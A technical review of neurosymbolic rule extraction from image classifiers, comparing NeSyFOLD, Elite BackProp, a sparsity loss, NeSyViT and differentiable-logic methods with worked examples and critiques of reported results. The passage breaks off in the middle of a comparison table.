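The rule sets shrank by 50% to 77%, a much larger reduction than NeSyFOLD-G achieved by grouping similar filters. Accuracy changed far less. Two thirds of the average accuracy gain comes from GT43, and without it the gain is under one point. The GT43 result is unstable, with a reported spread of ±13 points. If that is a standard deviation, four runs near 91% and one near 60% would produce it.

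*K* doesn't determine how many filters appear in the rules. P5 has five elites of five filters each, so at most 25 filters can belong to an elite, but the rules used 12. On GT43, the 43 elites have 860 places in total but there are only 512 filters, so some traffic signs must share filters.

Most of the accuracy gap remained. After Elite BackProp, the rules were 13 points less accurate than the original CNNs on GT43, 18 on P5 and 26 on P10. On P3.2 and P3.3, the gap grew by a point. Shorter rules with roughly the same accuracy still help a reader, provided the smaller set of filters still represents recognisable parts of a scene.

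### The cost to the CNN

Restricting what filters may respond to could make the CNN itself less accurate. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this with an index of class selectivity:

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is a filter's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and *r* is its mean activation on the other classes. If *m* is 9 and *r* is 3, the selectivity is 0.5, and a filter that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity of all convolutional layers to the loss, with a weight that could reward or penalise it, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

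Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three architectures they tried, including one similar to VGG16, even at the weakest setting. The accuracy of a ResNet18 on 200 classes of small photographs fell from 52% to about 25% under a strong reward, but rose to 54% under a moderate penalty on selectivity. Sparsity didn't explain the harm, because accuracy in one network had already fallen by 5% while most filters still responded to over 80% of images. Some filters had stopped responding to anything, but this didn't explain the harm either, because reviving them with a different activation function didn't restore accuracy.

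These results seem to conflict with those of Kasioumis and colleagues, whose CNNs became more accurate, but the two methods train filters toward different goals. A tree filter that responds equally to two of three road classes has a selectivity of only 1/3, so Leavitt and Morcos's reward pushes it to respond to just one of them. Elite BackProp does not penalize it if it belongs to the elites of both classes. Elite BackProp also adjusted an already trained network, with very small steps and a penalty on one layer, whereas Leavitt and Morcos trained their networks from the start and usually applied their reward to every convolutional layer.

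The number of classes probably matters as well. Liang and colleagues' gates raised accuracy by 0.2 points on the ten classes of CIFAR10 and by 0.7 on six kinds of animal, but lowered it by 1.9 on ImageNet. The last layer of their ImageNet network had 512 filters for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have its own.

Leavitt and Morcos returned to the question with Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which followed a ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply at first and then fell. Penalising selectivity from the beginning made the finished network worse, but a penalty that started after five passes through the images did little harm. Selectivity stayed high in the last group of convolutional layers, where switching off the most selective filters did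 more damage than switching off random ones. In the earlier layers, switching off random filters did more damage.

NeSyFOLD takes its bits from the last convolutional layer, where Ranadive and colleagues found selectivity useful. That makes Elite BackProp's choice of layer sensible, but it doesn't show that training a network to be more selective than it would become by itself is harmless. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in only the last three layers, accuracy still dropped at once. Padalkar and colleagues don't report their CNNs' accuracy after Elite BackProp, so any loss of accuracy on their seven datasets is unknown.

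### Wanted activity near the threshold

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the shorter rules to binarisation losing less information. This is plausible for unwanted activity. If a bed filter loses its weak response to bathrooms, its norms on bathroom images move towards zero, and fewer of them cross the threshold by accident.

Elite BackProp does nothing comparable for bedrooms. The term it adds only exempts the elite filters from the penalty, although Padalkar and colleagues describe it as reinforcing them. Only the classification loss can push these filters to respond more strongly, and the dense layers may already classify an image correctly when the norm is modest.

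Suppose the penalty has reduced the bed filter's norm to 0 on every bathroom image, while its norm on bedroom images is spread evenly between 0 and 20, depending on how much of the bed is visible. If the two classes are equally common, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 6.5 and NeSyFOLD's threshold is 7.5. The filter then counts as inactive on 38% of bedroom images, or 57% with the higher threshold that Kasioumis and colleagues used. The penalty on this filter is already zero, so it can't correct these bits.

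A corrective loss has to raise a filter's output on the images where the filter should be active, so that few outputs fall near the threshold. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues tested such a loss against an Elite BackProp baseline in 2025.

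## Training filter outputs towards 0 and 1

In January 2025, Padalkar and colleagues proposed a loss that sets a target for every filter on every training image. The target is 1 if the filter belongs to the image's class and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore penalizes a bed filter for responding weakly to a bedroom or strongly to a bathroom. They call it a sparsity loss because nearly all the targets for any one image are 0.

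### From norm to penalty

The loss takes four steps to compute:

1. Each class gets *K* filters from the last convolutional layer. *K* is 5 for P2 and the three-class sets, and 20 for P10 and GT43.
2. NeSyFOLD's formula, 0.6*μ* + 0.7*σ*, gives each filter a threshold *θ*, which then stays fixed.
3. For each training image, the method subtracts the threshold from the filter's L2 norm and applies a sigmoid function to the difference: *s* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(norm − *θ*)</sup>). The output *s* lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.5 when the norm equals the threshold.
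4. Binary cross-entropy measures how far *s* is from its target. The penalty is −ln *s* for a target of 1 and −ln(1 − *s*) for a target of 0.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss and the sparsity loss, with weights of 1 and 5. For a filter with a threshold of 8.8, three norms give these penalties:

| Norm | Output | Penalty if the target is 1 | Penalty if the target is 0 |
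|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 2.86 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

A norm of 9 is just above the threshold and incurs a sizeable penalty with either target. The network can reduce the penalty only by raising the norm for images of the filter's own class and lowering it for images of other classes. The strength of this push equals the difference between the output and the target. With a target of 1, the difference is 0.94 at a norm of 6, 0.45 at 9 and 0.04 at 12, so images already well above the threshold have little influence.

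If a bedroom image shows little of the bed and the bed filter's norm is 2, the new loss adds a penalty of 6.8, while Elite BackProp adds none.

The sigmoid is applied to the unscaled difference between a filter's norm and its threshold, so its output depends on the scale of the norms. If all the norms in the table were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 0.88 and the three outputs would be 0.43, 0.50 and 0.58. Even a norm of 0 would give an output of 0.29. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the filter's norms would remove this dependence.

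After training, a filter's norms should form two clusters. Suppose the norm is 15 on one class out of three and 3 on the others. Reapplying NeSyFOLD's formula to these norms gives a threshold of 8.2, which separates the clusters just as well as the original 8.8. But if the filter is active on only one of 43 equally common traffic signs, the formula gives 3.2, barely above the inactive norm of 3. For rare classes, keeping the threshold from training would be safer.

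On P2, two classes with five filters each use at most 10 of VGG16's 512 filters. The remaining filters have a target of 0 on every image, so the loss pushes the outputs of almost the whole layer towards 0. If 20 filters per class were chosen at random, about 168 different filters would be assigned to at least one class on P10 and about 420 on GT43, where many filters would have to be assigned to several signs.

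### Five training strategies

Padalkar and colleagues tried five ways of using the loss. In each case they started with a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 passes through the images:

- Late start: 50 passes with the classification loss alone, then 50 with both losses. At the halfway point, each class gets the filters that respond most strongly to it.
- By activation: both losses from the start. Each class gets the filters that respond most strongly to it under the ImageNet weights.
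- Random: both losses from the start, with randomly chosen filters for each class.
- Sparsity loss only: random filters again, but no classification loss.
- No threshold: random filters and both losses, but the sigmoid applies directly to the norm.

Each cell in the first table gives the accuracy of the rules in per cent, followed by the size of the rule set. The Elite BackProp column shows the results for NeSyFOLD when Elite BackProp is used for training.

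| Set | Elite BackProp | Late start | By activation | Random | Sparsity loss only | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 92 / 12 | 94 / 10 | 96 / 5 | 98 / 5 | 94 / 5 | 94 / 8 |
| P3.1 | 86 / 16 | 87 / 17 | 92 / 11 | 95 / 7 | 86 / 5 | 88 / 16 |
| P3.2 | 91 / 7 | 93 / 13 | 94 / 7 | 97 / 7 | 93 / 7 | 89 / 11 |
| P3.3 | 78 / 23 | 82 / 24 | 85 / 18 | 89 / 18 | 82 / 11 | 74 / 17 |
| P5 | 67 / 30 | 61 / 19 | 78 / 22 | 75 / 8 | 62 / 7 | 56 / 25 |
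| P10 | 44 / 65 | 44 / 50 | 63 / 35 | 61 / 29 | 48 / 16 | 8 / 1 |
| GT43 | 85 / 99 | 80 / 76 | 91 / 67 | 95 / 43 | 90 / 44 | 17 / 6 |
| Average | 78 / 36 | 77 / 30 | 86 / 24 | 87 / 17 | 79 / 14 | 61 / 12 |

The second table gives the accuracy of the CNN, followed by the fidelity of the rules, both in per cent.

| Set | Elite BackProp | Late start | By activation | Random | Sparsity loss only | No threshold |
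|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 95 | 97 / 97 | 97 / 98 | 50 / 49 | 96 / 94 |
| P3.1 | 94 / 87 | 94 / 89 | 94 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 33 / 30 | 92 / 89 |
| P3.2 | 96 / 92 | 96 / 94 | 96 / 96 | 96 / 97 | 33 / 32 | 96 / 90 |
| P3.3 | 89 / 82 | 88 / 85 | 88 / 91 | 88 / 89 | 33 / 32 | 87 / 75 |
| P5 | 85 / 70 | 85 / 63 | 84 / 78 | 85 / 75 | 20 / 15 | 80 / 58 |
| P10 | 70 / 49 | 70 / 48 | 69 / 66 | 69 / 63 | 10 / 7 | 21 / 0 |
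| GT43 | 98 / 85 | 98 / 80 | 97 / 90 | 98 / 95 | 3 / 3 | 94 / 17 |
| Average | 90 / 80 | 90 / 79 | 89 / 87 | 90 / 87 | 26 / 24 | 81 / 60 |

Random assignment gave the best average results, with 87% accuracy and 17 predicates, compared with 78% and 36 for Elite BackProp. The CNN lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on any dataset, even on P2, where the loss pushes the outputs of all but about ten filters towards 0. The gain in fidelity is harder to interpret, because when only a few filters respond, the dense layers and the rules have to rely on the same ones. They can then agree even if the rules reproduce nothing that the dense layers compute.

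The results for Elite BackProp match those in the 2024 paper on every set, so Padalkar and colleagues probably reused them. That weakens the comparison on P10, where the 2024 rules came from a selected 10% of the training images. If one bad run caused the baseline's wide spread on GT43, random assignment improved on a typical run by about 4 points rather than 10. The rule learner's settings may also differ. The 2025 experiments used a ratio of 0.8, which lets rules stop growing earlier than the 0.5 in the 2023 workshop paper.

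All the results come from one architecture. Each is an average of five runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so differences of a point or two between strategies mean little. The paper appeared as a preprint. In March 2026, *Publications*, Padalkar's own list of his work, omitted it but listed another 2025 paper on extracting rules from vision transformers. There seems to be no public code or independent replication.

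### Why random filters work

Randomly chosen filters do surprisingly well, even though a filter that already responds to beds looks like a better starting point for bedrooms than one that responds to dog fur. Training with the loss continues for 100 passes and can change what a filter detects. After training with random assignment on P3.1, the first bathroom rule used filter 145, which responded to toilets and sinks in the three images that activated it most.

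Padalkar and colleagues suggest that filters trained only for classification may be a poor basis for choosing which ones represent a class. A more specific explanation is that the filters chosen for different classes overlap. Some filters respond strongly to almost any indoor scene, so they could be among the top five for both bathrooms and bedrooms. Such a filter has a target of 1 for both classes and can't help tell them apart. If the two lists shared three filters, only two filters per class would distinguish bathrooms from bedrooms. Two sets of five chosen at random from 512 filters would share only 0.05 on average.

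Random assignment was 2 to 4 points more accurate than assignment by activation on five sets, but 3 points less accurate on P5 and 2 points less accurate on P10. It shortened the rules more consistently, from 22 predicates to 8 on P5 and from 67 to 43 on GT43.

The late start produced rules no more accurate than Elite BackProp's, a result that Padalkar and colleagues also attribute to the choice of filters. But the late start had only 50 passes with the sparsity loss, and the learning rate, which halves whenever progress stalls for ten passes, may already have been low when those passes began. A late start with randomly chosen filters would show whether the choice of filters or the timing caused the low accuracy.

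Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2019) report a similar result for image search in *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval*. They trained CNNs to convert each image into a short string of bits, so that similar images can be found quickly. Each class has a target string, and binary cross-entropy pulls the strings of its images towards that target. Target strings learned from the data worked no better than ones constructed in advance to be far apart, so the distance between the targets apparently mattered more than how closely they reflected the data.

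### What goes wrong without a threshold

A norm is never negative, so without a threshold the sigmoid's output can't fall below 0.5. Padalkar and colleagues argue that this makes irrelevant filters hard to distinguish from those assigned to a class. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rules use bits computed from the norms, not the sigmoid outputs, and a threshold applied afterwards would easily separate norms of 0 and 5.

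The threshold's effect at the start of training may matter more. A randomly assigned filter initially responds in much the same way to every class. Until it can distinguish them, the sparsity loss is lowest when its output equals the share of images on which its target is 1, which is 0.1 for a filter assigned to one of ten equally common classes. With a threshold of 8.8, an output of 0.1 corresponds to a norm of 6.6, and the filter stays active enough to learn to tell the classes apart. Without a threshold, the lowest possible output is 0.5, at a norm of zero, so the loss pushes the norm towards zero. A filter whose feature map is zero everywhere receives no signal about how to change its weights and may never recover.

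This would explain why the results get worse as the number of classes grows. The rules reached 94% on P2, where each assigned filter has a target of 1 on half the images, a proportion that an output of 0.5 matches exactly. They reached between 74% and 89% with three classes, 56% with five, and 8% with ten.

The accuracy for P10 is below the 10% expected from guessing. If four of the five runs each gave a single rule with one predicate that assigned the same class to every image, and the fifth gave no rules, the average accuracy would be 8% and the average size 0.8, which rounds to the reported 1. Filters that never respond would produce rules like these.

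On GT43, the CNN was still 94% accurate, so some filters must have kept responding, but the rules were only 17% accurate. The feature maps therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the signs, and the conversion to rules lost nearly all of it.

### Rules without a classification loss

When Padalkar and colleagues trained the CNN with the sparsity loss alone, it classified no better than chance. The rules extracted from it still averaged 79% accuracy with 14 predicates, making them slightly more accurate than Elite BackProp's rules and less than half the size.

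Training without the usual classification loss still uses the class labels, because the sparsity loss's targets come from them. A filter assigned to bedrooms has a target of 1 when the true label is "bedroom" and 0 otherwise, so the sparsity loss trains it to classify images as bedroom or not. On P2, five filters are trained this way for bedrooms and five for bathrooms. This leaves little for the rule learner to do. On GT43, random assignment gave 43 predicates for 43 signs, an average of one per sign.

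Padalkar and colleagues suggest that the sparsity loss separates the filters better when the classification loss doesn't constrain it. This fits the smaller rule sets obtained without the classification loss, but not their accuracy. With the same random assignment, adding the classification loss raised the rules' accuracy on every dataset, by 4 points on P2 and by 13 on both P5 and P10. This may be because the sparsity loss treats each filter separately, while the classification loss compares the scores of all classes on the same image. That comparison should help most when classes look alike, as they do in P5 and P10.

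### Where the remaining gap is

With random assignment, the rules were on average 3 points less accurate than the CNN, compared with 12 points for Elite BackProp. They were a point more accurate than the CNN on P2, P3.1, P3.2 and P3.3, but less accurate by 10 points on P5, 8 on P10 and 3 on GT43.

The one-point lead is small and may be mostly due to rounding, since accuracies of 97.4% and 97.5% would be reported as 97% and 98%. The four sets also share classes, with bathrooms and bedrooms in both P2 and P3.1 and desert roads in both P3.2 and P3.3, so they don't provide four independent results. The safer conclusion is that the gap disappeared on these sets.

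Similarity between classes may explain the rest. The CNN itself was only 85% accurate on P5 and 69% on P10, but at least 88% on the other sets. The number of classes can't explain the rest, because the gap was three times as large on five kinds of room as on 43 kinds of traffic sign.

Converting filter outputs to bits can lose the distinction between similar classes. Suppose a group of photographs shows open-plan flats that look much alike, with 40% labelled "living room", 35% "dining room" and 25% "kitchen". Binary cross-entropy is lowest when each filter's output equals the share of its class, so the three outputs approach 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. All are below 0.5, so all three bits are 0. A CNN can still pick "living room" as the most likely class, but the bits used in the rules don't show which class came closest.

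With two classes this doesn't happen, because the shares add up to 1 and one of them is at least 0.5. With three fairly distinct classes, such as desert roads, driveways and highways, few images should plausibly belong to all three. There are more classes of traffic sign, but signs are designed to be easy to tell apart. If this explanation is right, training filters towards 0 and 1 can't remove the loss from binarisation when the correct class for an image is uncertain.

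The length of the rules may also contribute to the gap on P5. Assignment by activation produced 22 predicates instead of 8 and cut the gap from 10 points to 6. On P10, it produced 35 predicates instead of 29, and the gap was again 6 points.

### Is binarisation the root cause?

Padalkar and colleagues identify binarisation after training as the root cause of the accuracy gap, and they take the smaller gap as evidence that their loss function prevents most of the damage. Their result is consistent with that claim, as is Chan and colleagues' finding that rounding did not reduce accuracy in a network trained with binary activations, although the design of that network's output layer guaranteed this.

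The late start fits the claim less well. It followed roughly the same schedule as Elite BackProp but replaced the penalty with a loss that pushes norms away from the threshold. The average gap hardly changed. The gap narrowed by 1 to 5 points on the four small sets but widened by 5 or 6 on P5 and GT43. Perhaps 50 passes were too few to make the outputs nearly binary. Comparing the share of norms close to the threshold before and after training would show whether they were.

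A larger difficulty is that the sparsity loss both makes filter outputs nearly binary and trains particular filters to represent particular classes. Either change could make the rules more accurate. A filter that reliably indicates the class is useful to a short rule set even if its norms are graded, as long as few of them are near the threshold.

Machine learning researchers have long used the second change without extracting rules. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a codeword, a string of bits, and trained one yes-or-no classifier for each position. Their system classifies a new example by collecting the classifiers' answers and picking the class with the nearest codeword. One of their codes for the ten digits has 15 positions, and any two codewords differ in at least seven of them, so the system still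 picks the right digit if up to three answers are wrong. With one classifier per class, any two codewords differ in only two positions, so the system can't reliably correct even one error. Output codes improved accuracy on new examples for both decision trees and neural networks. *HiER-BLS* (2026) uses the same scheme, with −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1.

The sparsity loss in effect applies a 512-position output code to the filters instead of the output units. With random assignment on P2, the codewords for bathrooms and bedrooms normally have five 1s each, in different places, so they differ in ten positions. This code could in principle correct four errors, but it may correct fewer in practice, because Dietterich and Bakiri showed that a code works only if the errors in different positions are fairly independent. Five filters that learn the same distinction from the same images will often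 fail on the same difficult photographs.

A filter can divide *k* classes into two groups in 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> − 1 ways, which gives 1 for two classes, 3 for three, 15 for five and 511 for ten. A filter on P10 could learn to respond to a random half of the rooms, and the codewords would then be much further apart. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) reports a similar experiment with networks made of logic gates. The usual output layer gives each class its own block of outputs, much as the sparsity loss gives each class its own filters. Replacing the blocks with a random codeword for each class raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 50.7% to about 54.8%.

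Such codes would be a poor fit for readable rules. A filter that responds to bathrooms, offices and hotel rooms has no obvious name, and finding the nearest codeword means comparing all the bits, which a short list of rules can't do. Dietterich and Bakiri describe the same conflict in digit recognition. In a six-position code where each position records a meaningful feature, such as whether the digit contains a vertical line, the codewords for 4 and 5 differ in only one position.

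*Deep Representation Learning with Target Coding* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) found that training deep networks towards error-correcting codewords also encouraged features that separated the classes better than those learned from the usual targets, which have one output per class. So it is plausible that a good part of the gain from the sparsity loss comes from its class targets and would remain if the outputs were less binary.

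### A control that would separate the two

The missing experiment is a loss that makes outputs binary without assigning classes to filters. Yuan and colleagues already use one alongside their class targets, because they found that the targets alone don't guarantee fully binary outputs. For an output *s*, its penalty is

ln cosh(|2*s* − 1| − 1)

This penalty is 0 when *s* is 0 or 1 and largest when *s* is 0.5. For the norms of 6, 9 and 12 from the first example, the penalties are 0.007, 0.36 and 0.003, whatever the class of the image. A filter's norm can be on either side of the threshold and have a small penalty, as long as it isn't close to the threshold.

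Adding this penalty to the ordinary classification loss would give one of four networks needed for a full comparison:

| | Graded norms allowed | Norms pushed away from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No classes assigned to filters | ordinary training | classification loss and class-free penalty |
| Classes assigned to filters | classification loss and reward for selectivity | classification loss and sparsity loss |

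A variant of Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity index, with each filter's class chosen in advance, would work for the lower left cell. The index uses only average responses, so it doesn't directly penalise individual images near the threshold. All four networks would need the same number of training passes and the same rule learner settings, and the two in the lower row would also need the same random assignment.

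If binarisation is the root cause, the class-free penalty should close most of the gap. If the class targets matter more, the selective filters should close most of it, even though their outputs are still binarised after training. Binarisation could also matter more on P5 and P10, where many images are ambiguous, than on the other sets.

Selective filters may also be easier to binarise, which would make the comparison harder to interpret. To check for this, a researcher could measure how much accuracy each network loses to binarisation by comparing two linear classifiers from the sequence of five, the one on norms and the one on bits.

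## Other ways to fit the features and the decision layer to each other

In the CNN experiments so far, training ends before rule learning begins. Even the 2025 sparsity loss only makes filters nearly binary and class-specific, and FOLD-SE-M then learns the rules from the resulting bits. If the training loss depended on the decision in its final form, the network could correct the errors that this form causes. Researchers have done this to different degrees.

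### Rules from a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional filters to use as predicates. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Attention layers repeatedly update each list with information from all the others. One extra list, the class token, gathers information about the whole image, and a final linear layer normally computes the class scores from this token.

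Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced this final layer with 128 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the class token's 768 numbers and applies a sigmoid to get an activation between 0 and 1. After training, their system, NeSyViT, rounds each activation to 0 or 1 and passes the results to FOLD-SE-M.

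The training loss has three terms and leaves out the usual classification loss. The first is a supervised contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs. For an image *i* and another image *p* of the same class, it is

−ln [ exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>·*z*<sub>*p*</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*a*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>·*z*<sub>*a*</sub>/*τ*) ]

Here *z* is an image's list of 128 activations, normalised to length 1, *a* runs over all the other images in the batch, and *τ* is a constant. Suppose *τ* is 0.5 and a bedroom image is in a batch with one other bedroom and one bathroom. If its dot products are 0.9 with the bedroom and 0.3 with the bathroom, the loss is 0.26. If they are 1 and 0, the loss falls to 0.13. Activations are never negative, so a dot product of 0 means no unit is active on both images. This term is therefore already lower when different classes activate different units.

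The second term is the entropy of each activation, −*z* ln *z* − (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *z*). It is 0.69 at an activation of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99, so minimising it pushes each activation towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, regardless of the image's class.

The third term, an L1 penalty, is the average activation, and it pushes all units towards 0. On the Places sets, the entropy and L1 terms have equal weights, which moves the turning point from 0.5 to 0.73. An activation of 0.6 therefore falls towards 0 unless the contrastive loss counteracts this.

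| Set | Plain transformer | NeSyViT's rules | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| P3.1 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| P3.2 | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| P3.3 | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| P5 | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| P10 | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| GT43 | 99% | 98% | 51 |
| Average | 93% | 98% | 12 |

The rule learner has little left to do, as it did after training with the sparsity loss. On GT43 it produced 43 rules for 43 signs. On P10, some classes share a unit and a second unit tells them apart:

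```
dining room if unit 122 and not unit 97
office      if unit 122
```

Like Yuan and colleagues' penalty, the entropy term makes outputs binary without using the classes. NeSyViT always combines it with the contrastive loss, which does use them, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters more. But the appendix to Padalkar and Gupta's preprint lists a weight of 4 for the contrastive loss on GT43 and 0.001 for each of the other two terms. Even with so little weight on the entropy term, the rules reached 98%. At least for traffic signs, separating the classes seems to have been enough to make the activations safe to round.

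### What the 5.14% gain is measured against

Padalkar and Gupta report that NeSyViT is 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer, which is the difference in percentage points between the two models' average accuracies. Their introduction gives 5.5%, which matches the same difference as a share of the transformer's 92.86%. Half of the gain comes from P10, and the average gain on the other six sets is 3 points.

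The standard transformer has the same architecture but was trained with the ordinary classification loss, so the comparison changes both the training and the form of the decision. On GT43, NeSyViT also had a learning rate ten times as high. The rules themselves probably didn't cause the gain. A rule like "office if unit 122" checks whether one weighted sum of the class token is above a threshold. The layer that NeSyViT removes computes a weighted sum for every class and picks the highest, so it should be able to do at least as well with the same class token.

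Padalkar and Gupta don't report a control with an ordinary linear layer on top of NeSyViT's trained features. If that layer also reached 94% on P10, the result would be due to the contrastive loss, and the rules would lose no accuracy. If it reached 97%, the rules would lose three points, which the comparison with the standard transformer would not show.

The P10 result of 94% also needs an independent check, because neither VGG16 nor the plain transformer exceeded 76% on these similar rooms. If it is right, few of these photographs are ambiguous, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap that the sparsity loss left on P5 and P10. The cause would be the features that VGG16 learned.

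### Soft connectives and the return to true or false

NeSyViT's loss refers to bits and classes but not to rules, whereas differentiable rule learners put the rules into the loss. They replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, and the logical connectives with formulas. In product logic, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. Each candidate condition has a weight that determines how strongly it belongs to a rule, and gradient descent adjusts these weights along with those of any underlying network.

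At the end the learner rounds everything to 0 or 1, and this can change its answers. Suppose a rule joins seven conditions with "and", and each has a value of 0.9. Their product is 0.48, just under 0.5, so the soft rule is false. But all seven conditions round to 1, which makes the rounded rule true. A rule that uses "or" can change from true to false. Four conditions with values of 0.2 combine to 0.59, which counts as true, but each of them rounds to 0, so the rounded rule is false.

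One remedy is to round during training as well. But a small change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't update the weight. The straight-through estimator rounds the weight to compute the prediction, but uses 1 as the derivative of rounding when it computes the gradient.

For example, a weight of 0.4 rounds to 0, which leaves its condition out of the rule. If the loss has a slope of −0.5 with respect to the rounded value and the learning rate is 0.3, the weight rises to 0.55, which rounds to 1 and adds the condition to the rule. The true gradient would never have moved the weight from 0.4. But the slope measures only the effect of a tiny step away from 0, while the rounded value jumps all the way to 1. If that jump increases the loss, the next update may remove the condition again, and the condition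 can keep entering and leaving the rule.

### Connectives that survive rounding

*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids the mismatch by using Gödel logic, in which "and" is the minimum of its inputs and "or" is the maximum. Seven conditions at 0.9 then give 0.9, and four at 0.2 give 0.2, so both examples keep their answers after rounding. The same is true of any formula, unless a value is exactly 0.5. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding before or after taking a minimum or maximum gives the same result. "Not" is also unaffected, because 1 − *x* is always on the opposite side of 0.5 from *x*.

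The learner also has to decide which conditions go into a rule. Bizzaro and Daniele add a choice operator to the logic, so that "[bed, toilet] and not sink" stands for two candidate rules, one with "bed" and one with "toilet". Each option has a learned parameter, and the weights come from three steps:

1. During training, the method adds random noise to the parameters, because minimum and maximum easily leave gradient descent stuck.
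2. It subtracts the average of the two largest parameters from all of them.
3. It applies a sigmoid function to the results.

For parameters of 2, 1 and −1 without noise, the second step gives 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the weights are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08. Exactly one weight is always above 0.5, so rounding selects one option.

On 12 tabular datasets, Bizzaro and Daniele compared their method with the Multi-Layer Logical Perceptron (MLLP), which uses product logic. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally. The table gives the averages over the 12 datasets and four individual results.

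| Data | MLLP before rounding | MLLP after rounding | Logic of Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 tables | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Census incomes | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Bloggers | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Chess endings (18 classes) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Letters (26 classes) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

MLLP lost 3 points on average to rounding, and 9 on chess. Logic of Hypotheses loses nothing at this step, but it was less accurate than the rounded MLLP on the two tables with the most classes. Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that their method's handling of many classes is the cause. On the other ten tables, its average matched the unrounded MLLP's 0.87. Lossless rounding therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules were accurate beforehand. Similarly, binary training in CRISP's networks moved part of the loss into the training itself.

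Their experiment with noughts and crosses comes closest to a CNN with rules on top. They replaced each symbol on the board with a photograph of a handwritten digit: 0 for a cross, 1 for a nought and 2 for an empty cell. A small CNN turned each cell into three values between 0 and 1, and a two-layer rule learner used them to predict whether crosses had won. The only label was the result of the game, so the network had to learn to recognise the digits through the rules. The loss contained the decision in a form that rounding could not change.

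Over 30 runs, the version that joins "and" clauses with "or" was more accurate than all the other models, and in four runs it found the perfect formula, with one clause for each of the eight winning lines. MLLP's rounded rules were less accurate. Differentiable logic networks, which learn a two-input logic gate for each node, did about as well as some of the other models before rounding but failed after it. Handwritten digits are far easier to recognize than rooms, and each board cell needs only three concepts, so it is unclear whether the same training would work on Places.

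The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine, a variant of the rule learner in CRISP, needs no rounding because its clauses are discrete throughout training. It slides each clause over an image, and the clause is true if its conditions all hold in at least one small patch. Each possible condition has a counter and is included in the clause while that counter is above its midpoint. Simple reward rules raise or lower the counters in response to training examples, without gradients. Training therefore uses the same form of decision as the finished model, but as in CRISP, that form is a vote among many clauses about pixels.

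### Five features per class

Another group of methods shortens the weighted sum instead of using rules. Thomas Norrenbrock and his colleagues in Hanover choose a small decision layer, freeze it, and continue training the network below it. The loss in this last stage is therefore computed with the same decision layer as in the finished model.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) mostly uses ResNet-50 and treats its 2,048 averaged feature maps as features. It selects 50 of them and allows only weights of +1, 0 or −1 times a constant between a feature and a class. On average, each class has five non-zero weights. The method starts from a sparse layer with weights of varying size, keeps the largest ones and gives them all the same size, their average. It then trains the features with this layer fixed, computes a new layer for the changed features, and repeats the process.

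Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, drop the negative weights and give every class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1. They choose the features and their classes together by maximising

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *a*<sub>*cd*</sub> *w*<sub>*cd*</sub> *s*<sub>*d*</sub> − Σ<sub>*d*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *r*<sub>*de*</sub> *s*<sub>*d*</sub> *s*<sub>*e*</sub> + Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *b*<sub>*d*</sub> *s*<sub>*d*</sub>

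Here *s*<sub>*d*</sub> is 1 if the model keeps feature *d*, and *w*<sub>*cd*</sub> is 1 if class *c* uses it. The first sum rewards features that correlate with their classes, the second penalises pairs of features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that respond in a small area of the image. No two classes may have the same five features, but 50 features allow about 2.1 million sets of five, far more than the number of classes. The search takes a few hours for 200 classes and about 11 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

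*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also forces similar classes to share four of their five features. It sets negative feature values to zero and adds a loss that strengthens the five features of the true class and weakens the rest.

The table compares accuracy on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The second row gives the accuracy of a sparse layer of the kind Wong and colleagues fitted to frozen features.

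| Decision layer | CUB | ImageNet | Features in total | Features per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense layer | 86.6% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
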